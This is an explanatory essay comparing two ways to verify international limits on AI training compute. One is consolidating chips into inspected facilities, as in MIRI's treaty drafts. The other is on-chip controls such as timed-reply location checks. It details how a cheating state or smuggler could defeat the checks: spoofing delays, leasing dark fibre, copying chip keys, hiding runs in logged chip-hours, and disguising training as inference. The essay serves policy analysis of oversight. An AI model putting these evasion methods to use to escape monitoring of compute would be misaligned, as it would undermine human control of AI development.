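# Verifying limits on AI computing: gathering chips into inspected facilities or controlling them where they are

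## What a compute limit is and what checking it requires

A compute limit is a rule that caps how much computing power a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or how much anyone may hold in one place without monitoring. Several groups of researchers have proposed such limits as the center of an international agreement, mostly because they fear that very capable AI systems could escape human control or help people build weapons. Governments that signed would need verification, meaning procedures for checking that the others are keeping the rules. Researchers have proposed two main methods. Consolidation gathers AI chips, the processors that do the arithmetic of AI, into declared facilities, which are data centers that their owners report to a verifier and open to inspection. On-chip controls leave the chips where they are and rely on functions built into each chip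 to report or restrict its location or use.

### Why training takes so many chips

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its output. Each round of adjustment takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, most of which many processors can do at the same time. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations in it. They rate chips by speed, in operations per second, and convert the speeds of different chips to a common unit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets one such unit, the H100-equivalent, at 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. The paper is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,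 a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI. Its rule for counting FLOP takes either the 16-bit equivalent or the raw number of operations, whichever is higher, so a developer can't lower its count by switching to a less precise number format.

The totals have grown very fast. Training GPT-2 took OpenAI about 2 × 10^21 FLOP and training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). One H100 running at full speed would need about 640 years to do the GPT-4 computation. Ten thousand H100s would need a little over three weeks, and somewhat longer in practice, because chips working together spend part of their time waiting for one another.

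### Why the proposals count computing power

Governments care about what a model can do, and Scher and colleagues would rather limit that directly. But nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing can only happen once the model exists, when someone may steal it. Computing power can serve as a proxy because it is easy to define and depends on physical chips. These chips are expensive and specialised, and the largest models need thousands of them.

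AI chips also depend on very few manufacturers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates packaging for leading AI chips. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. According to Belfield, many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each sensitive good on the international nuclear control list has 6 to 59.

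The main weakness of compute as a proxy for ability is that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 to keep out the same models. Their draft treaty therefore also restricts some AI research. Counting chips does not check compliance with those restrictions, because algorithms have no supply chain to monitor. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe how a cheater could develop a forbidden method on a small secret cluster and then use it in a permitted training run on monitored chips. They therefore want inspectors to review the code of permitted runs for unfamiliar techniques.

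### The limits on the table

Governments have so far used FLOP totals to trigger extra scrutiny. Belfield reported in 2024 that 10^26 FLOP had become a common threshold for requirements such as notifying the government or submitting to outside testing. The treaty proposals go further and would ban training above some total. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the limits from four 2025 proposals: the Scher draft, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues.

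| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Limits on computing speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above roughly 100 H100-equivalents, ban above roughly 10,000 |
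| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents, ban above roughly 100,000 |

The bans differ by a factor of a thousand. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would still let a developer train a model with fifty times the computing power used for GPT-4, while a limit of 10^24 would allow only a twentieth of GPT-4's total. By mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the lower limit. Scher and colleagues set it low to leave a margin against better algorithms, and they treat all their numbers as guesses for negotiators to revise.

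The last column matters for verification because inspectors can find and count chips, whereas a total in FLOP, which is speed multiplied by time, leaves little physical trace once the run is over. The 16-chip rule is meant to keep unmonitored clusters so small that a forbidden run on any one of them would take impractically long.

### The verifier's three jobs

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any hardware capable of breaking the agreement must be controlled, and they divide the work accordingly.

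A verifier has to know where the existing chips are. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, counted 20.2 million leading AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller firms and unknown owners. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch AI's public catalogue of individual data centers covers about 15% of the chips, partly because Epoch AI looked only for the largest sites.

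A verifier also has to track each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the building where it ends up. The narrow supply chain makes this the verifier's easiest task, and if it succeeds, the search for untracked chips has to happen only once, when the agreement begins. Factories need closer monitoring than sales. Chips go out of use within a few years, but a country that built up its own production and then left the treaty could keep making them for much longer, according to the treaty commentary on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares on the dangers of superintelligence.

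The verifier must also check what the known chips are doing, because the same hardware trains new models and runs existing ones, and most proposals would permit running existing ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes one way to do this. The data center keeps a register of its work, and the verifier checks samples of it, perhaps by rerunning them. The data center then has to show that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be hard against an opponent trying to disguise the work.

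Consolidation does these jobs by having people inspect declared facilities. Each government reports its larger clusters and moves them into these facilities, where inspectors count the chips and compare serial numbers with the list. New chips go straight from the factory to such a facility, so a large group of chips anywhere else is a violation, whatever it was computing. Inspectors can watch the work in person and through cameras, and if doubts remain they can insist that the operator cut the power. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately if governments are willing to admit inspectors. The list may still miss chips that governments did not declare and intelligence did not find.

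On-chip controls would work remotely. In a location check, a chip that holds a secret key signs a reply to a server at a known place, and the time the reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. The maker can build this function in before sale, so that the check can detect a diverted chip when it next connects, but a chip that its owner never connects sends no reply. The maker can also require an operating licence, a signed permission without which the chip stops or slows. To help check and limit how it is used, a chip can produce an attestation, a signed report of its own state, and its firmware, the low-level software that starts and runs it, can restrict what it does. Much of this does not yet exist in a form that would withstand a determined attack. Scher and Thiergart expect a secure version to need new chips, or an extra processor beside the old ones. They see theft of the chip's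 secret key as the main danger, because whoever has the key can fake the chip's location.

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and four include some form of on-chip verification. Only the Scher draft calls for gathering the chips together. The proposals mostly agree on inspection but disagree on whether inspectors need the chips gathered first.

### Rival states and smugglers

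If the United States and China agree to a limit, the party that might cheat is a government, which has its own engineers and intelligence services and can keep foreigners out of its buildings. Scher and Thiergart assume this kind of opponent throughout. Neither government can give orders to the other's companies, and each has reason to distrust equipment the other designed.

No such treaty is in force. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", the Trump administration's name for talks on AI (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The stated purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits, and the two governments also promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne 2026, *Trump,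 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither agreement limits computing power, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for their treaty does not exist.

Practical work on tracking chips comes mostly from export control. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. The cheaters in this case are smugglers or dishonest resellers, and the government that sets the rules also has authority over the American companies that design most of the chips. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a 2026 indictment of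 three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly showed inspectors dummy servers with copied serial-number stickers after the real ones had gone to China.

Export control has also prompted the on-chip checks being developed for the wider market. Engineers have built a rudimentary location check for the H100, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on its later Blackwell chips. Google has tracked its in-house chips for some time, Reuters reported, but for its own security. In the US Congress, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have some means of showing whether they have been diverted. A House committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and by mid-November legislators were negotiating it as part of the annual defense bill, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The Commerce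 Department would choose among several methods, including inspections and location checks. Nvidia's trade association has called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor, says Nvidia's own staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

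Avellar and Grunewald hope that export control will serve as a trial run for future treaties. It probably will for the routine parts, such as registers of serial numbers and networks of servers that time chips' replies. But export controls and treaties have different standards of success. A method is useful against smugglers if it raises their costs, and Avellar and Grunewald accept that their methods can be beaten. Scher and colleagues want a treaty under which nobody, anywhere, ever builds a superintelligent system in secret. A location check that catches most resellers may do little against a state that can take chips apart in a laboratory. A treaty partner also wouldn't simply accept controls that an American company had installed. American calls for location checks have already led China's cybersecurity regulator to summon Nvidia for questioning, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds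 location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*.

The choice between consolidation and on-chip controls depends largely on evasion, intrusion and concentration of power. Evasion is the chance that a determined cheat trains a forbidden model without being detected, or is detected too late for the discovery to be useful. Intrusion is what the verifier learns about a company's models, its customers or a state's military work. Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information. Concentration of power concerns who could stop other people's computing, such as an inspectorate with access to every large data center or the holder of the signing key, the secret key that authorises firmware and licences for millions of chips. Reducing one of these problems can worsen another, since an inspector with more access to a building is harder to fool but also sees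 more.

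## The case for gathering AI chips into declared facilities

Two treaty drafts from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describe how consolidation would work. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Scher and colleagues revised it for their November 2025 paper. The articles on gathering chips are almost identical, but the drafts differ on who is in charge. The book's version creates an International Superintelligence Agency, whose own staff would inspect the sites and answer to a council of 15 countries that usually decides by majority. The revised version begins with a council of two, the United States and China, each with a veto. The two governments would check on each other, and a technical body would coordinate the work.

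### The 16-chip rule

Under Article V of both drafts, every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in a facility that its government has declared. In 2025, sixteen H100s cost about $500,000. An owner could keep two eight-chip H100 servers in a building without declaring them, but a third server would bring all 24 chips under the rule. One of Nvidia's NVL72 systems, which link 72 newer chips, alone exceeds the limit. Chips also count as a single cluster if the connections between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they work on the same job over any network.

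Large data centers would stay where they are and keep their owners, and inspectors would come to them, so less hardware would move than "gathering" suggests. Scher and colleagues say in their appendix that sites with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually convert in place if the operator can secure the building. Clusters below 1,000 would move into a larger facility, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers do with rented chips. Each facility should be easy to reach, perhaps within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights, and a government that spread its chips over too many sites would have to merge some of them.

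Governments would have 120 days from the treaty's start to finish this and submit a register giving the location, type, number and serial numbers of the chips in each cluster and how the chips are connected. They would have to update the register at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips afterwards would have to give 14 days' notice. The book's draft would require that the agency have a chance to watch the move. Scher and colleagues go further and would require the technical body's approval. A broken chip would still count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, so that an owner couldn't write off good chips as scrap and sell them.

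MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) tightens the rule by also requiring clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount on 16 H100s, to register. This makes it harder to train one model across many small clusters.

### Where the number 16 comes from

An H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, a less precise format (FP8) that developers have begun to use for training, as on the 16-bit numbers that define the H100-equivalent. Scher and colleagues assume FP8. They also assume 50% utilisation, meaning that the cluster reaches half of its theoretical speed. The doubling and the halving cancel out:

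16 chips × 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second

At that speed the cluster needs about 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, the total above which the drafts require monitoring, and about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins. So the rule can't enforce the lower limit, because anybody with 16 chips could pass it without an inspector knowing. MIRI accepts this because models trained at that scale have so far looked harmless. The rule is meant to enforce the upper limit, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* notes that a two-year run would be unprecedentedly long and that someone might detect it. The 50% figure is also optimistic for a cheat, so a real run would probably take longer.

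The same calculation for other cluster sizes shows why the biggest sites come first. The last column gives the timetable from Scher and colleagues' appendix.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Monitoring in place by |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |
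| 1 | 32 years | Never |

The notes to both drafts also sketch a slower start, in which governments declare sites above 100,000 chips in the first 10 days, sites above 10,000 in the next 30, and progressively smaller sites after that. Either way, the largest sites are the most urgent because they could finish a forbidden run soonest. They are also the easiest to find, and relatively few of them hold most AI chips, so inspectors would be monitoring most of the world's chips long before they reached most of the clusters.

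Staging gives a dishonest government more time to hide chips, as MIRI admits. The appendix timetable also fits only the smallest cluster in each band. A cluster of 900 chips, for example, could finish a 10^24 run in 13 days, yet its monitoring need not begin until day 100. The two-year deadline for the smallest clusters also conflicts with the 120-day deadline in Article V. Negotiators would have to choose, and only the shorter deadline fits the purpose of the rule, if governments can meet it.

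### What inspectors would do inside

Monitoring starts with counting the chips, and inspectors would check only a random sample of those declared. This would reveal chips that the operator has declared but sent elsewhere. The smaller the gap inspectors want to find, the more chips they have to check. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips at a site but has secretly removed 100, enough to complete a forbidden run in four months. A random sample of 300 would include at least one of the missing chips about 95% of the time. Inspectors would need to examine the chips themselves, because the smugglers in the Super Micro case allegedly fooled inspectors with stickers.

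A count can be out of date as soon as the inspectors leave, so they would put tamper-evident seals on the equipment. A broken seal shows that somebody opened a rack or a chip's housing between visits. Scher and Thiergart point out that seals don't prevent tampering, and deter it only if the treaty has penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, already uses this method, with more than 23,000 seals in place and over 1,400 surveillance cameras.

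Cameras would allow closer monitoring between visits. International inspectors would probably install their own and point them at the chips. The recordings would show anyone adding or swapping chips. They would also show anyone changing the network cables, which matters for a restriction described below.

To stop chips from leaving, everything that enters or leaves a facility would pass through a few gates that both sides watch. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors at the gates of certain former missile plants could weigh, and in some cases x-ray, departing vehicles big enough to carry a missile. Chips are much easier to carry out than missiles, so the searches would have to be finer. Scher and Thiergart still think a data center's existing fences and cameras would probably be enough, if both sides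 could monitor them.

All of this establishes that the chips are there, but not what they are computing. The simplest way to rule out every kind of forbidden computing is to switch them off. Under Article VII of both drafts, if inspectors can't get enough assurance about a group of chips, the operator must cut the power and the inspectors must keep checking that it stays off. An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them running at full power would draw about 7 megawatts, which is hard to hide from an inspector who can read the power meter. Switching the chips off also stops permitted computing, including the chatbots and other services that people already rely on, so the drafts treat it as a fallback.

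If chips stay on, inspectors need some way to separate training from inference, the everyday running of finished models. One option is to slow the connections between groups of chips. When thousands of chips train a model together, each group works on different data, and after every step the groups must exchange their proposed changes to the model, which takes an enormous amount of traffic. A group that is only answering users' questions sends out little more than text. Inspectors could therefore divide a data center into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. The operator could still run a chatbot but couldn't efficiently combine the pods for a large training run. Scher and Thiergart like this method because it works with minor changes to existing equipment and doesn't require anyone to see the operator's code. It would hamper permitted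 services that send images or video, and it will become less effective if developers get better at training over slow connections.

The more thorough method is the operator's register of work, kept in chip-hours. One chip running for an hour uses one chip-hour. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about speed, a 10^24 run takes about 280,000 chip-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 240,000 chip-hours a day and nearly 88 million a year, so a cheat who spread the run over a year could hide it in 0.3% of the site's time. At a site with 100,000 chips, 0.03% would be enough. The operator would have to account for almost every hour, including idle ones, and the verifier would need to add up the gaps across sites, because a cheat could split the run between them.

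The log contains only the operator's claims, so the verifier would check it by rerunning samples of the work. The operator has to save enough information about each job for someone else to rerun part of it and compare the results. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares this to checking a cryptocurrency transaction, where the check takes far less computing than the original work. If an entry records a week of inference but the chips were training a new model, the rerun won't match what the operator recorded. Rerunning samples tests only the jobs in the log, so the verifier also needs a count of the chips to know how many hours of computing the site had. Without that total, an operator could hide a forbidden job by leaving it out of the log.

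Re-running also requires a facility that both sides trust not to leak anything, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". The verifier needs the code and often the model itself, and a government might guard these as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. The book's draft assigns the re-runs to a facility belonging to the international agency. Scher and colleagues say only that the technical body would coordinate them, which leaves open whose building and chips the two governments would trust.

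Scher and Thiergart also describe a less demanding check. An inspector reads the code of an approved job once while measuring how much power the chips draw, and afterwards monitors only the power. They think that without reading the code, an operator could make training look like inference in the power readings by running it about 20% more slowly. A state that badly wanted a forbidden model would accept that delay.

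Both drafts allow training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP under supervision. The book's draft gives the agency 30 days to respond to a proposed run, and the run is approved if the agency neither responds nor asks for more time. The stricter draft by Scher and colleagues requires American and Chinese inspectors to be present at the facility, approve the run in writing, and check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list.

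### Is inspection the only method ready now?

MIRI's main argument for consolidation is that the alternatives aren't ready. In their notes on Article V, both *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and Scher and colleagues describe consolidation as "currently the only feasible option" short of destroying the world's AI chips. They don't object to on-chip controls in principle, but they think today's chips couldn't withstand a cheating government that owned them. Controls delivered through new firmware have a more basic flaw, since the owner can decline to install the update, whereas inspectors need only permission to enter.

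MIRI bases its estimate of the wait for on-chip controls on a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. They expected good controls to take two to five years to develop, with less secure but possibly workable versions available in months. Their estimate assumes that capable states will try to break the controls secretly but will face serious consequences if caught. MIRI saw no significant progress in the following year, so it restarts the two to five years from late 2025. The controls must then be installed, which might take four years if new chips have to replace the old ones. MIRI hopes that adding the controls to existing chips would take one or two years, provided that somebody is already tracking those chips.

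In total, that is three to seven years with retrofitting, or six to nine if governments wait for replacement. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart were somewhat more hopeful about one design, a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof case. They estimated one to two years for development and about a year for production and fitting.

These numbers support consolidation as the only method ready now, which is a narrower claim than "the only option". MIRI wants a halt that could last for decades, and by its own estimates on-chip controls could take over some of the work within the first ten years. MIRI acknowledges this and wants governments to begin developing the controls now. The argument for consolidation is therefore strongest if the treaty comes soon, and MIRI imagined it starting one or two years after the draft was published. If governments took until the mid-2030s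 to agree, and chip makers had spent the time building and testing secure controls, consolidation would no longer be the only method ready, and that reason for moving chips would no longer apply.

The condition attached to the retrofit estimate helps MIRI's case, however. Nobody can retrofit a chip without knowing where it is, and a government that wanted to keep some chips free of controls could fail to bring them in. A treaty that relied on on-chip controls for existing chips would still need the first half of consolidation, in which chips are declared and counted. It might not need the second half, in which small clusters move into declared facilities and inspectors stay there, because owners could take their chips back if the controls worked.

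Some parts of the inspector's job could be ready sooner than others. Scher and Thiergart think a register of chips and a physical count could each be in place in less than a year, shared control of the gates in less than two years, and location checks by timed signals in two to four. But they say most of the verification methods they reviewed need years of research, including re-running samples, which depends on the trusted facility. If a treaty began next year, inspectors could establish where the declared chips were. To check and limit what the chips were doing, they would have to rely mostly on slow connections between pods, watching the work, and the power switch. Scher and colleagues accept this and say chips might have to stay off until better methods arrive. At first, inspected chips may therefore be able to do less than uninspected ones, which would make inspection harder to sell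 to the companies that own the chips.

With consolidation, governments also know where each other's chips are, an advantage that doesn't depend on timing. If one breaks the rules, the others can disable its chips more easily, and knowing this might deter it. The host government knows where the chips are too, and might seize them. MIRI also grants that such a central system could serve an authoritarian government, though it considers an unrestrained race to superintelligence the greater danger.

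### Objections: the threshold, the cost and the small owners

At the speed calculated above, 16 chips would need about 40 years to match the computing that went into GPT-4, which did not cause a catastrophe, so a critic might reasonably ask for a limit of 64. MIRI's answer is that the ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, far below GPT-4's total, and 64 chips would get there in six months. Better algorithms would shorten the training time further. At the estimated threefold improvement each year, 16 chips could after one year train in eight months a model that would previously have taken them two years. Sixteen is already looser than the limit of eight advanced chips that the book describes as clearly safe and that Scher was still using in his talk in August 2025. Both drafts allow the limit to be lowered to eight if 16 proves too generous.

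I find the opposite complaint more damaging, that 16 is too few for anyone to police.

MIRI concedes that clusters of this size probably can't be monitored reliably. In its notes on Article V, it writes that data centers with 10,000 chips are likely to be easy to find, that 1,000 is unclear, and that below 100 the search may become quite difficult. A limit of 1,000 would be much easier to enforce, but a legal, unmonitored cluster could then train a forbidden model in less than two weeks. The low limit still helps because honest owners will register their chips, which leaves fewer for inspectors to search for, and because inspectors who find 200 undeclared chips in a warehouse don't have to prove what the chips were computing.

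Moving the chips would cost money, and the notes on Article V don't estimate how much. MIRI responds that most chips wouldn't move, and that the owners of the rest would keep their property and could go on using it for permitted work. Governments could encourage cooperation by buying chips outright or by offering cheap electricity to owners who brought them in early. They could also buy broken chips at a discount so that nobody repaired them. The US government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public use, as long as it paid fair compensation. Transport is probably a small part of the total cost. The ban on large training runs would cost the leading companies far more, and they would bear that cost under any method of verification.

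Finding room for the chips is a harder problem. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that finding large data centers might take days or weeks, while gathering chips could take longer because the receiving sites may need to build more capacity. Epoch AI's count, described earlier, left 3.36 million leading chips with smaller firms and unknown owners. If a tenth of those had to move, and each used as much power as an H100, the receiving sites would need about 235 megawatts for the chips alone, before any cooling, and nobody builds that much capacity in 120 days. Scher and colleagues want governments to prepare receiving sites before the treaty takes effect. If the sites weren't ready, the chips could wait in declared storage with the power off. That would satisfy the inspectors, but small owners would lose the use of their chips in the meantime, while the large data centers kept running.

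The rule would affect universities and small firms most. According to MIRI's *Summary*, 16 H100s is about the size of the cluster at a well-funded university lab. Such a lab would narrowly avoid the rule, but chips in the same building count together, so the rule would apply to two labs that shared a building and owned 16 each. MIRI doesn't think using one's own chips remotely would be a great hardship, since many researchers already rent computing from cloud companies. That is reasonable for a lab that only wants to run programs, but less so for engineers who need to handle the hardware, or for a hospital that keeps its AI servers on site so that patients' records never leave the building.

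The rule would also cover computing that has little to do with AI. Every supercomputer counts as a covered cluster, including those used mostly to model the weather or simulate materials. Under Article V, governments should also avoid housing AI chips alongside ordinary computers, because a mixed building is harder to check. Many data centers mix the two today. MIRI says separating them might cause more trouble than inspecting them together. In that case, negotiators could drop the clause and keep the rest of the article.

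## The case for checking chips where they are: location

Small owners would gain most from a system that left chips in place, because consolidation would hurt them most. With a location check, a hospital could leave its AI servers where they are and would only have to keep them online so that each chip could answer an occasional short message. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), the answers would also help the owner because they are evidence that the chips have not gone to a banned buyer. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that such evidence could let governments relax export bans that now cover whole countries.

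Remote location checks can also cover far more chips than inspectors can. If the 3.36 million chips held by smaller firms and unknown owners were in groups of 100, inspectors would have to visit 33,600 sites repeatedly. A modest network of servers could message every one of those chips daily, provided the chips were online.

### Timing a signed reply

The chip maker gives every chip its own secret key. To check a chip, a server at a known location sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server records how long the round trip took. The signature identifies the chip. The number must be random because a cheat could otherwise collect signed replies in advance and store them on a computer close to the server.

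Light travels about 200 km through glass fibre in a millisecond, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 km of distance. If the reply arrives after 20 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 2,000 km away. It may be much closer, because signing the number and passing through network equipment also take time.

One server can only place the chip somewhere inside a circle. Suppose a second server, 3,000 km from the first, also gets its reply in 20 milliseconds. The chip must then be where the two circles overlap, a lens-shaped area about 1,000 km wide and 2,600 km long. More servers shrink the area. IAPS expects such methods to locate a chip to within 10 to 1,000 km, depending on the number of servers and how the software combines their results.

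A regulator who only wants to keep chips out of one country needs to know that each chip is closer to the server than the forbidden territory is, not its exact position. Qingdao, in China, is about 600 km from Seoul, so a chip that answers a server in Seoul in less than 6 milliseconds can't be in Qingdao. The Russian territory of Kaliningrad is about 100 km from Gdansk in Poland, so a chip in Gdansk would have to answer a local server in less than 1 millisecond to show that it isn't in Kaliningrad.

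Ordinary internet traffic is often much too slow for this. IAPS gives an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, which shows only that the two are within 35,600 km of each other. No two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that slow can't rule out any location. The servers therefore have to be near the chips and well connected to them. IAPS thinks several servers per region would be enough in regions far from China and Russia, such as South America and Africa, while parts of East Asia and Eastern Europe might need one for each large city.

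### Cheating the clock

A cheater can easily delay a reply by holding it back or routing it indirectly. This widens the circle in which the chip could be, so the chip may look farther from the server than it is but never nearer. A smuggler in Qingdao gains nothing from the delay if the regulator counts every slow reply as a failed check, as IAPS recommends. Added delay is more useful against software that estimates the chip's most likely position. IAPS cites 2010 experiments in which added delay moved the estimated position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of going undetected.

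Speeding up a reply is harder but sometimes possible. Because internet traffic takes detours, a regulator might assume that signals travel much slower than 200 km per millisecond and draw smaller circles to match. A cheat could then make a distant chip look near by leasing "dark fibre", a private line without the detours and queues. IAPS estimates that such a line between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which a large smuggling operation could afford.

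If the regulator sticks to a signal speed of 200 km per millisecond, dark fibre no longer helps a cheat, because light in it still travels through glass. Radio and satellite signals can go faster, at up to 300 km per millisecond. If the regulator allowed for that speed, a 20-millisecond round trip could mean a distance of up to 3,000 km, and no cheat could beat the limit. But IAPS's trials with real connections suggest that this stricter rule might fail more than half of the chips that were where they should be. Repeating the check would help a little, since network delays only add time and the regulator can keep the fastest reply.

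All of this depends on the chip's key staying secret, because a computer next to the server could use a copied key to answer at once while the chip itself worked on another continent. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead, but so far have tested this only on a small scale. The servers also need protection, since IAPS cites a calculation that a cheat who controlled a third of them could shift a chip's apparent position by about 700 km.

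### What the CSET simulation found

In October 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, which compares five categories of methods for checking whether exported chips are still where they should be. They assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The table compares their findings with Avellar and Grunewald's effectiveness ratings for similar methods.

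| Method | What happens | CSET's verdict | Avellar and Grunewald's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Inspectors visit and check the chips | Meets all four criteria | High |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in chips that the regulator picks | Not secure enough | High |
| Video inspection | Inspectors look around by video link | Not secure enough | Medium |
| Inventory management tools | Software keeps track of the owner's chips | Not secure enough | None given |
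| Geolocation by satellite or nearby networks | The chip reports signals that it receives | Not secure enough | None given |
| Geolocation by timed replies | Servers time the chip's signed answers | Meets all four criteria | High |

Satellite positioning is not a reliable way to check where chips are because the signals can be faked cheaply. IAPS cites a demonstration that cost about $200. The signals also may not reach the inside of a data center.

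The two groups disagree about mail-in inspection. Avellar and Grunewald would have the regulator pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A chip already smuggled to another country would probably miss the deadline. They expect little disruption, since data centers already replace about nine in every 2,000 chips a year because of faults. But they admit that an owner could move a serial number onto a different chip. CSET's lower rating therefore seems fairer, at least until embassy staff can test chips rather than only read their labels.

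CSET then compared the cost-effectiveness of the two remaining methods. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies in any scenario. CSET still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up a suspicious result.

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware for timed replies would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Spread across a million chips, the higher figure is $12.50 a year per chip, and each chip costs around $31,000. Checking one more chip adds almost nothing to the total, whereas each additional inspection requires another trip.

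Each of the ten million scenarios is a set of assumed numbers. Running so many shows that the finding doesn't depend on one guess about costs, but it can't correct an assumption that all the scenarios share. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have diverted, because researchers have to estimate the total from the cases that came to light. Feldgoise says it is also unknowable how many smugglers the checks would deter.

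The team acknowledges that timed replies need a secure enclave, a protected part of the chip that holds the key, and that not every export-controlled chip has one. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary by Mark Dalton, reports this and other details of the study. CSET prefers to put the signing function in firmware. Ordinary software would be cheaper but less secure, and new hardware would be the most secure but wouldn't help with chips already sold. The team also acknowledges that a chip can lose its connection, and Avellar and Grunewald add that the method doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers often have them.

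### Why a known location is not enough

Finding the most chips per dollar is a sensible goal for catching smugglers but a weaker one for enforcing a compute limit. Smugglers moved an estimated 450,000 chips into China in two years. If checks had exposed 99% of them, the remaining 4,500 could still complete a 10^24 FLOP training run in less than three days, assuming they were as fast as H100s and were gathered in one place.

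Governments are also harder opponents. IAPS sorts cheats by their resources and by how much they fear being caught. It puts treaty verification among the hardest cases, where it wants "provably secure" protection, and it doesn't expect timed replies to be reliable in every case against sophisticated opponents. A treaty would add a problem that export control mostly avoids, because locating chips precisely inside China would require servers close to them, and Chinese agents could reach those servers.

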